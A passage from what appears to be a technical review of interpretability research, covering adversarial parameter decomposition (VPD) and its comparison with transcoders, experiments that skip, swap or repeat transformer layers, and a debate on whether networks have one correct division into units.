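Each piece has rank one, so it has the form $uv^\top$. It takes the input's component along a read direction $v$ and outputs a proportional amount along a write direction $u$. The read direction is $(1,1)$ for the left piece and $(1,-1)$ for the right piece.

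Suppose every input is a multiple of $(1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$. For $(1,1)$, the left piece gives $(4,4)$ and the right piece gives $(0,0)$. For $(1,-1)$, the left piece gives $(0,0)$ and the right piece gives $(2,-2)$. Each input therefore needs only one piece, even though both kinds of input use all four weights in $W$. Neither piece belongs to a single neuron, since each affects both outputs.

We could also split $W$ into its columns:

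$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

These pieces also have rank one and add up to $W$, but each input requires both pieces. If the inputs were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ instead, splitting by columns would be better. The weights alone do not determine the pieces, so a method has to examine how the network uses the weights on real data.

### From attributions to adversaries

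Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from early 2025, was the first of three closely related methods. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes it, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component of the weights matters for a given input. It then runs the network again using only the sum of the few most important components. Training pushes this second run to match the original output, all the components together to sum to the original weights, and each component to have low rank.

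An APD component can span every layer, but storing it takes as much memory as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduced the memory needed by using rank-one pieces, called parameter subcomponents, each confined to one weight matrix. It also replaced the gradient estimates with a learned prediction of which pieces the network doesn't need, and tested these predictions by removing pieces at random. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, this made the results less sensitive to the researcher's settings.

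Random removal was too weak a test for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained with random removal could look good on average, yet removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces made the predictions worse than random guesses. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations during training.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

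$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave out. A penalty on the squared entries of $\Delta$ keeps it small. The number of pieces, $C$, can exceed the number of rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

A separate transformer takes the model's activations at every layer as input and assigns each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. It predicts that a piece with importance 0 can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, and that a piece with importance 1 must stay.

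To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ lies between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, one with importance 0.6 can drop to 0.6, and one with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder $\Delta$ always has importance 0. VPD then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the original predictions and those of the altered network. It does this once with random values of $r_c$ and once with values that an adversary has adjusted, by gradient ascent, to make the divergence as large as possible. Training reduces both divergences.

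Removing all the unimportant pieces together would be a simpler test, but it would accept false decompositions. Consider a matrix that copies its two-number input, and three training inputs of length 1 that point at 0°, 60° and 120°. A decomposition could give each input $x_i$ its own piece, $x_i x_i^\top$, and mark only that piece as important for that input. With everything else removed, the output is exactly right, even though the pieces just list the training inputs. VPD's test detects the problem because, for the input $(1,0)$, leaving on the piece made for 60° adds about $(0.25, 0.43)$ to the output, which makes it too long and points it in the wrong direction.

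Two more penalties keep the description short. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over all tokens in a batch. Apart from a constant factor, the penalties are

$$\sum_c s_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c).$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. This raises the penalty on an importance of 0.1 from 0.01 to about 0.4, so small importances eventually go to zero.

The logarithmic penalty discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs. Suppose one piece does two jobs, each needed on 8 tokens, and no token needs both. Splitting it into two pieces leaves the simple sum at 16 but lowers the logarithmic penalty from $16\log_2 17 \approx 65$ to $2 \times 8\log_2 9 \approx 51$. Bushnaq and colleagues added the logarithmic penalty after finding pieces that seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the read direction and the other when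 it pointed the opposite way. They do not claim that it is the best measure of simplicity.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 pieces were in use by the end of training. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero at a given token, or about eight or nine per matrix, although each matrix could have a rank of up to 768.

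The table shows the model's loss when predicting text with different pieces switched on, where lower is better. The last column compares each version with the original model at earlier stages of training, so 11.8 per cent means that the altered model predicts no better than the original did after 11.8 per cent of its training.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
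| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Every piece at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With 205 pieces, the loss is 2.94, and the typical probability of the correct next token is about a fifth lower than in the original model. The model does better with random strengths, which suggests that the "unimportant" pieces together still contribute something. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10 per cent when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. The two percentages are hard to compare because GPT-4 is such a different model.

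The 205 pieces also don't fully describe what happens at a token, because a separate transformer has to select them by assigning importances. Judging by its dimensions, that transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being analyzed.

The adversarial results are worse, because removing some combinations of pieces marked unimportant destroys the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the altered model matches the original predictions far less well than a uniform guess would.

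Some weakness of this kind may be unavoidable. Suppose 1,000 idle pieces each add a tiny disturbance of 0.01, positive or negative at random. Their sum is usually about 0.3 in size, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a disturbance of about 5. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same removals for every text in a batch when they evaluate the decomposition, so it has to find flaws that affect many texts. They believe a decomposition could be much more robust than theirs, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

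This matters for combining explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model. If one set of pieces explains one prediction and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still produce both predictions. That holds only if the pieces added for one prediction do not disturb the other.

### Attention spread over several heads

VPD splits the query matrix of a whole attention layer, with the heads stacked on top of each other, and treats the key, value and output matrices in the same way. A piece of the query matrix has one read direction $v_c$, while its write vector has a separate section $u_c^h$ for each head $h$. The attention score between positions $t$ and $s$ in head $h$ is then a sum over pairs of query pieces $c$ and key pieces $c'$,

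$$z^h_{t,s} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c\cdot x_t)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot R_{t-s}\,u_{c'}^h\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_s),$$

where $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the rescaled residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $R_{t-s}$ is a rotation that tells the head how far apart they are. The outer factors are the same for every head, and only the middle one differs. A single pair of pieces can therefore direct attention in several heads at once.

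In the model's second layer, one head places about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. Someone analysing the model by heads would call it the previous-token head, although other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query piece and a key piece that, in several heads, interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones.

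They tested this by removing query pieces from the layer and measuring average attention at each distance. Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference.

The test shows that several heads rely on the same direction in the residual stream to find recent tokens, but it's weaker evidence that they carry out a single mechanism. VPD's pieces span all the heads by default, unless training makes their weights vanish in some of them. The query piece was important at 96.7 per cent of tokens and the key piece at 99.8 per cent, so they are closer to a constant background than to a rule for particular situations. The heads also mostly collect different information from the recent tokens, since the directions they read from overlap about as little as chance would predict.

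The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that responds to boundaries such as punctuation and line breaks. Together they make most heads in the layer attend to earlier boundaries, at distances that vary by head. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and directs attention to an earlier "it" or "there", mainly through one head, with a smaller contribution from a second. Heads are therefore a fairly good unit for analysing some computations but a poor one for others, and a method that decomposes all the heads jointly can reveal the difference.

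### Comparison with transcoders

Because transcoders replace MLP blocks, Bushnaq and colleagues compared them with VPD on the four MLP blocks of the same model. They replaced all four at once with either transcoders or the active VPD pieces and measured how much the loss rose. VPD had a better balance between loss and the number of active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce activations layer by layer. This was true whether they counted active parts per module, active parts per MLP output or active parameters.

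The comparison favours VPD because VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which the test also measures. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. One set of transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

These transcoders had a different weakness, in that they did badly on the kind of activations they weren't trained on. When several transcoders replace several MLP blocks, the later ones can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain errors from earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations with errors. Those trained on activations with errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when they received the original ones. With VPD, the loss rose by 0.32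 to 0.42 in both situations, and also when only one block was replaced.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors and did not reproduce each block faithfully. That seems right, but VPD also had more varied training. Each training step alters pieces in a random selection of matrices, so its training covers both clean and disturbed activations, while each transcoder's training covered only one condition. A transcoder trained under the full range of conditions might be just as stable.

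Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD and transcoders on feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a general feature into many narrow ones. They repeated VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of pieces. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens, with similar loss and sparsity. For transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. This is good evidence that VPD does not fill extra capacity with narrower pieces, and its requirement that pieces be removable in any combination explains why.

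A second measure of splitting is less convincing. It is the share of pieces in a small decomposition that have more than one close match in a larger one, where a close match is a write direction with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The share was 57 per cent between a small transcoder and one with eight times as many features, and 2.7 per cent between the smallest and largest versions of VPD. But when Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several times with different random starting points, the best match for a write direction had an average similarity of only 0.48. If most pieces have no close match, few can have two, so VPD's low figure may not show that its pieces split less.

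Transcoders trained layer by layer were much more consistent between runs, with an average best match of 0.81. Those trained on the final predictions scored 0.44, so the training target seems to account for much of the difference. VPD finds a similar number of pieces in each run, but the pieces differ.

### Do the pieces cross layers?

VPD's pieces can span attention heads but not layers. A single piece cannot even cover a whole MLP block, because the block has one matrix before its nonlinear function and another after it, so anything the block computes needs at least two pieces.

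Bushnaq and colleagues offer a way to join pieces afterwards, by grouping those that are important at the same tokens. For $k$ groups, they minimise the description length

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens at which at least one piece in group $i$ is important and $r_i$ is the number of pieces in the group. The term $\log_2 k$ is the cost of naming a group, and $\alpha$ sets the cost of describing each piece in it.

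Suppose two pieces are each important at 100 tokens and there are $k = 10{,}000$ groups, so $\log_2 k$ is about 13.3. If the two are important together at 90 tokens, merging them reduces the total description length if $\alpha$ is below about 60. If they are important together at only 10 tokens, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.7. The size of the groups therefore depends largely on the researcher's choice of $\alpha$, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. They rarely used the groups, because most single pieces were already interpretable.

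The method also groups pieces only if they are important at the same token. In induction, one piece might look for a word from the current position while another marks that word much earlier in the text. The method would never group these two pieces, even though they belong to the same mechanism.

Bushnaq and colleagues mostly traced how pieces in different layers influence each other on a particular prompt, rather than studying groups of pieces. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. They found two MLP pieces, one in each of the last two layers, that contribute strongly to this prediction. Removing one lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Probability shifted towards other closing symbols, so the pieces seem to help choose the right kind of bracket.

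The computation clearly extends over several layers, but the number of pieces it appears to need depends on the test. A graph of 14 pieces was enough to predict the bracket when everything else was switched off, but it failed completely when an adversary could switch other pieces back on. For the shorter text "< u", a graph that withstood such an adversary had 162 pieces. Neither graph can replace the model, because each records how strongly one piece influenced another but not the function that connects them.

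This evidence supports only part of the original claim. VPD shows that useful parts of the weights can cross the boundaries between heads. APD's design also treated a mechanism as a single object extending over several layers, but VPD has not tested that idea on a language model.

### Editing weights and an outside test

If a piece of the weights is a real mechanism, changing it should change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its write direction so that the model would predict "o" next, making a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. They compared the edit with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model through a small addition to its weights. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the edit, with fewer side effects both near the emoticons and in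 other text. A LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable example.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on larger models. They split one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, and compared VPD with a transcoder and with their own method, ASPD. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four text passages in which a piece was active and one in which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

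| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, also trained on the matrix's own output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were hardly more coherent than chance. Cao and colleagues also tested editing by removing the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and checking whether that feature changed more than others did. VPD's edits were 0.5 to 0.9 times as precise as removing random pieces, while ASPD's were 2.7 to 6.7 times as precise.

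Cao and colleagues blame VPD's training signal, which travels back from the final predictions through every later layer. But giving VPD a target at the matrix itself raised its interpretability scores only slightly, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison may also have disadvantaged VPD. Cao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their network for predicting importance was smaller than the one Bushnaq and colleagues used. They also gave VPD's penalties the same weights in all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning them for each model. The results give serious reason to doubt that VPD works at scale, but they do not show that a careful application to a large model would fail.

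ASPD combines dividing weights with dividing activations. It learns a sparse set of features from the residual stream and switches on each piece of the matrix when the matching feature is active. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can be described the same way, because each of its features acts as a rank-one piece that switches on and off.

VPD therefore differs in also requiring that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the unimportant ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues left both requirements out of ASPD after finding that they had mixed effects on VPD and generally made transcoders worse. But their tests measured whether pieces were coherent and easy to edit. Neither test would show whether a set of pieces computes its output the way the original network does, which is what Bushnaq and colleagues say the requirements are for.

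## Does the order of the layers matter? Experiments that skip, swap and repeat them

Most accounts of how heads, features or parameter subcomponents work together assume that their order in the network matters. Researchers can test this by rearranging or removing a trained network's layers and measuring what the network can still do.

Swapping two layers changes the graph itself, not just the schedule, because it changes which layer takes the other's output as input. The residual stream between layers is still a complete cut after the swap, so these experiments test whether a layer is a meaningful unit of work and don't affect Mayer's argument about what a run must hold.

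### What each view predicts

Suppose two neighbouring layers receive a stream $x$, and let $f$ and $g$ be what the first and second layers add to their inputs.

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Original order | $x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$ |
| First layer skipped | $x + g(x)$ |
| Layers swapped | $x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$ |
| Layers in parallel | $x + f(x) + g(x)$ |
| First layer copied over the second | $x + f(x) + f(x + f(x))$ |

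If each layer is a distinct step that works on the previous step's result, all of these changes should do serious damage. If neighbouring layers make similar additions to a shared stream, the changes should all be fairly harmless, including replacing one layer with a copy of its neighbour. But layers might also make different additions that hardly depend on each other. Swapping them or running them in parallel would then do little harm, while skipping one would lose its contribution, and a copy of its neighbour would not replace it.

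### Residual image networks

Some of the earliest evidence comes from image classifiers with skip connections. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer residual network, made of 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10 and removed one block at a time. Removing a block had no noticeable effect unless that block lowered the image's resolution, in which case the effect was modest. When they removed 10 blocks together, the error rate was only about 20 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for guessing. When they swapped random pairs of blocks, the error rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. By contrast, a 15-layer VGG network without skip connections fell to chance when it lost any single layer.

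Veit and colleagues explain the difference by expanding the network into paths, as Elhage and colleagues later did for transformers. The network's 54 blocks give $2^{54}$ paths, and removing one block leaves half of them, while removing a layer from VGG breaks its only path. The number of paths can't be the whole explanation, because removing 10 blocks leaves only about one path in a thousand, yet the network keeps most of its accuracy. The paths must therefore differ greatly in importance. Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the training signal came through paths of fewer than about 20 blocks.

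VGG's collapse is also weaker evidence for distinct steps than it looks. Without skip connections, nothing makes neuron 5 of one layer mean the same as neuron 5 of the next. Two VGG layers could do nearly the same job in different coordinates, and removing one would still leave the following layer with input it could not use. Skip connections make the blocks more likely to share coordinates, so the experiment is more informative in residual networks.

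### Skipping and reordering in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-choice predictions. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, where swapping did less than deleting.

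Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried more drastic changes. Their title compares the layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes or none. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and with BERT-Large, an older model with 24. They left the outer layers alone and altered a middle section of growing size. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

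1. running the middle layers in parallel, averaging their outputs, and feeding the average back in for three rounds
2. running them in a random order (averaged over 10 orders)
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them in parallel once
5. skipping them
6. replacing each of them with a copy of the centre layer

The last change soon reduced Llama2-7B's performance to chance. Most of this ranking is consistent with layers that make different additions and depend on each other only to a limited extent. The layers still help when they run in the wrong order, so their presence matters more than their order. Replacing them with copies of one layer does worse than skipping them, which suggests that they are not interchangeable. However, running one layer twenty times may push the stream far outside its usual range, and that alone could ruin the output even if the missing layers did similar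 work.

Order still matters somewhat, since running the layers in a random order did better than running them in reverse. Both use the same layers, but a random order leaves about half of all pairs of layers in their original sequence, while the reverse leaves none.

The parallel results are harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues average the outputs. If ten layers each add something to the same input, the average contains only a tenth of each addition. Repeating the parallel step restores some of the lost strength. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, but the same pattern would appear if the extra rounds only made up for the averaging.

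A direct comparison of copying and swapping supports the idea that layers differ but can often trade places. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each change moved a model's predictions. In all the models he tested, swapping two layers changed the predictions no more than copying one over the other, and in the Pythia models the gap grew during training. In GPT-2 Medium, copying was fairly harmless for 98 of the 276 pairs of layers, mostly in the first half of the network. Garcia also used the two measures to choose which layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, the choices based on swapping did several times less damage than those based on copying, while in Llama-3.1-8B the two did equally well. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, but it shows that two layers can be equivalent by one measure and not by the other.

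### Running neighbours in parallel

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, avoided the averaging problem by adding up the outputs of parallel layers, as in the table of arrangements above. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Llama 2 7B normally has a perplexity of 6.2.

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
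| Layers 15 to 25 in random order | 9.1 |
| Layers 17 to 27 all in parallel | 9.3 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 |

Running layers in parallel pairs cuts the successive steps from 32 to 19 and affects most of the network, yet it does no more damage than shuffling a much shorter stretch of layers. Calvo González and colleagues tried pairs because they assumed that order matters less between close neighbours than between distant layers. Groups of three performed worse.

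The rise in perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1 means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 16 to 11 per cent, though the researchers call the damage minor. Their practical version, which parallelises fewer layers and changes the calculation slightly, generated text about 1.2 times as fast and kept 95 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy on standard tests.

### Which tasks suffer

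For Llama2-7B, Sun and colleagues summarise five benchmarks by their median, which would stay the same if the two worst scores fell to zero, so a good median can hide a complete failure on one kind of task. The worst results were mostly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions. Scores on tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, held up better. When the middle layers ran in parallel, every score except the one for GSM8K declined gradually.

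Sun and colleagues suggest that mathematical problems require steps in a particular order within a single pass through the network. The length of the answers may also contribute. Suppose a solution contains ten tokens that the model must get right, and after a change to the layers it has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right. It then gets all ten right only 60 per cent of the time, or about 4 per cent of the time if the chance per token is 72 per cent. A small loss per token can therefore ruin a long calculation even if the order of its steps is intact. This doesn't explain ARC, where the model only has to choose among given answers, so both effects may be real.

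Later deletion studies point the same way:

- *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing certain single layers sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming, while summaries stayed largely stable. A summary can be good in many different wordings, but one wrong number spoils a calculation.
- In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 percentage points on GSM8K in the worst cases, with sharp drops at layers 6, 23 and 35. Layer 35 is at the very end of this 36-layer model, where damage is to be expected, but the other two are not.
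- *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) looks at questions that a model could answer both freely and from a list of options. After pruning, the model often still picked the right option but no longer produced the answer by itself.

So a middle layer can look dispensable on ordinary text or multiple-choice tests and still be essential for a particular calculation.

### Do models use their depth?

If multi-step problems depend on the order of layers, harder problems might use more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on GSM8K problems and measured how much this changed what all later layers added.

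Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but affected the next-token prediction about as much. The later layers therefore seem to do important work while depending little on each other, as in the third view. Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half this way had almost no effect on the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and does not compute intermediate results for later use.

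They then calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. If $e_\ell$ is the influence of layer $\ell$, the score is

$$d = \sum_\ell \ell\,\frac{e_\ell}{\sum_m e_m}.$$

The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. With 20 examples at each level, the experiment could have missed small differences. A model could also handle a harder problem by using the same layers at more token positions, for example while writing out its solution, which the score would not measure. The result is evidence against the idea that a model computes each further step of a problem in a deeper layer, but not against multi-step computation in general.

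Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread the smaller model's steps over more layers. As with model stitching, similar information at two places doesn't prove that the networks compute it in the same way.

This pattern may come from how language models are trained. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation did use more depth, and the effect was stronger in a model that shares its weights across layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports unused depth in Qwen-2.5 models of several sizes and training types, but cautions that better-tested measures of it are still needed.

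### What surviving a swap can show

Swapping two layers can leave a network's output unchanged even if the second layer depends on the first. Suppose the stream is a single number, the first layer adds half of its input to the stream, and the second adds all of its input. Starting from 1, the original order gives 1.5 and then 3, and the swapped order gives 2 and then 3. In the original order, though, the second layer adds 1.5 instead of 1 because the first layer has already changed its input. Running the layers in parallel shows this dependence, because both then receive 1 and the result is only 2.5. A swap that leaves the output unchanged therefore shows that the two layers commute on the inputs tested, but not that they are independent.

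Swapping two neighbouring layers is also a small change, because it reverses the order of only one of the 496 pairs of layers in a 32-layer model. If a head in layer 2 marks the previous token and an induction head in layer 6 uses the mark, the first head still runs before the second after any such swap. Csordás and colleagues found that the layers that build directly on each other are few and not necessarily close together. A mechanism of this kind could depend strictly on order and still work after any swap of neighbours.

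Larger changes can be much more harmful in other models. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tested transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, their average accuracy fell from 80.6 per cent to 65.0 when the layers ran in a shuffled order and to 68.2 in reverse. The reversal also moved the first and last layers, which Sun and colleagues kept in place, so part of the damage may come from moving those layers.

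Order can even determine the method a network uses. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a model that chooses the order of its layers for each input. On sudoku and maze problems, different orders of the same layers carried out different solution strategies, and the researchers could make the model use a particular strategy by changing the order. The model learned during training to rearrange its layers, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

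Failures also need careful interpretation, because a change may break a network by giving a layer unfamiliar input, even if the layer's usual work was not essential. The strongest evidence comes from comparing changes that give the layers equally unfamiliar input, such as a random order and a reversed one.

### Stages of depth

The uneven damage led Lad and colleagues to propose that language models work in four stages:

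- **Detokenisation:** the earliest layers combine nearby tokens into words and names. Attention is most local here, and one early head in Pythia 2.8B gathers the pieces of long words at their last token.
- **Feature engineering:** the next layers work out meaning in context. Simple classifiers that tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences do best on middle layers, although the stream there does not yet favour a particular next token.
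- **Prediction ensembling:** from about the midpoint, neurons that promote specific tokens become common, and the likely next token emerges.
- **Residual sharpening:** in the last layers, neurons that suppress specific tokens take over and remove unlikely candidates.

They tested the final stage by taking a group of five layers and running each one twice. In the second half of the network, this made the predictions more confident, as expected if those layers sharpen predictions.

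The stages describe averages over many tokens. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different courses. Other researchers divide the layers differently. Sun and colleagues distinguish a beginning, middle and end, because the stream vectors within each are similar, while Csordás and colleagues found one sharp change near the midpoint. Similar stream vectors are weak evidence for a stage, since each layer passes on most of what it received.

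Repeating a group of layers is a better test of whether the group is a unit, because the group must then accept its own output as input. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains from repetition in models not trained for it. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), repetition helped models that had gained layers during training, and the best groups to loop were usually near the middle. According to *CircuitProbe* (2026), running a group twice improved models with under 3 billion parameters by 0.4 per cent (one question on its 250-question tests) to 10 per cent, but worsened models with 7 billion or more. These results suggest that neighbouring layers in some models read and write compatible information, but they don't establish where one group ends and the next begins.

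The best evidence for groups of layers comes from vision. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) divided the layers of image transformers into consecutive groups by the similarity of their activations. They trained a substitute that replaces each group with one layer, repeated as many times as the group had layers, to reproduce the activations at every depth as well as the final output. For the image model DINOv2, a substitute with two repeated layers recovered 96 per cent of the original's accuracy, measured with a simple classifier on the features, and one with three recovered 98 per cent.

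Training a new layer to imitate a whole group shows that a repeated operation can approximate the group's work, but not that the original layers were copies of each other. Jacobs and colleagues therefore also swapped original layers. Swaps within a group preserved accuracy, but swaps between groups made the model collapse. Layers in the same group also tend to be closer together, which could account for part of the difference. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that the published substitutes still need several distinct layers and perform worse than the networks they imitate. A vision transformer can also be designed with one repeated layer from the start, as in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026), but this isn't evidence about ordinary networks.

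Together, the experiments suggest that groups of layers describe how processing changes with depth better than single layers do. The first layer is a clear exception, and in some models so is the last. In the middle of a language model, a layer's exact position usually matters little, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer is a separate step. But the layers within a middle group still make different contributions, and a few can be indispensable for mathematics. An analyst can use groups to decide where in the network to look for a kind of processing, but explaining a particular calculation still requires finding out which parts inside the group perform it and which of those parts depend on each other.

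## Is one division correct, or does it depend on the purpose?

Groups of layers are useful for some questions and smaller parts for others. Realists about units think both approximate one correct division that researchers have yet to find. Pluralists think a network has several good divisions and the choice between them depends on the question.

### Joints or levels

If a network has definite parts, a good method should find the same ones whatever its settings. Sharkey and colleagues apply this standard to sparse autoencoders, whose features depend on their training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked good features for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. The autoencoder's training text doesn't change the model, so it shouldn't affect the results of a method that finds the model's fundamental units. A realist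 can still hold that the features are real and that each autoencoder may find only some of them, since it can't learn a feature that is never active in its training data.

Mayer similarly wants equivalent computational systems to receive equivalent descriptions, even if one is a neural network and the other is a Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) that simulates it.

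Pluralists start from the fact that mechanisms are nested. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general recipe for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. All three descriptions can be true of the same training run. The first is enough for comparing families of methods, but only the last would let someone repeat the run. Philosophers of science call this general view explanatory pluralism, and according to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, it allows several explanations to coexist if they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. A pluralist can still agree with a realist that many divisions are wrong.

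In the comments under Mayer's post, a reader called hold_my_fish wrote that there was "not going to be one true underlying framework for computation", because many different systems can compute the same functions, just as mathematicians have several equivalent definitions of the number $e$. Mayer replied that this equivalence concerns only inputs and outputs, whereas he wanted to describe what a system does internally. Different sorting algorithms, for example, produce the same sorted list by different steps. To sort 3, 2, 1, one algorithm might swap neighbouring numbers three times, while another swaps the 3 and the 1 once. The difference matters to him because we can't predict from a record of past outputs what a system will do with new inputs.

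Mayer is right that there are facts about a computation beyond its inputs and outputs, but his examples don't show that each computation has only one correct division. Even when we know that a program sorts by swapping neighbours, we can accurately describe it one swap at a time or one pass through the list at a time. To make progress, the two sides need a test of whether a description fits the internals.

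### Causal abstraction

The most developed test is causal abstraction. A researcher proposes a simple model of the computation with a few variables, then checks whether changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. If $L$ is the network and $H$ the simple model, they must satisfy

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

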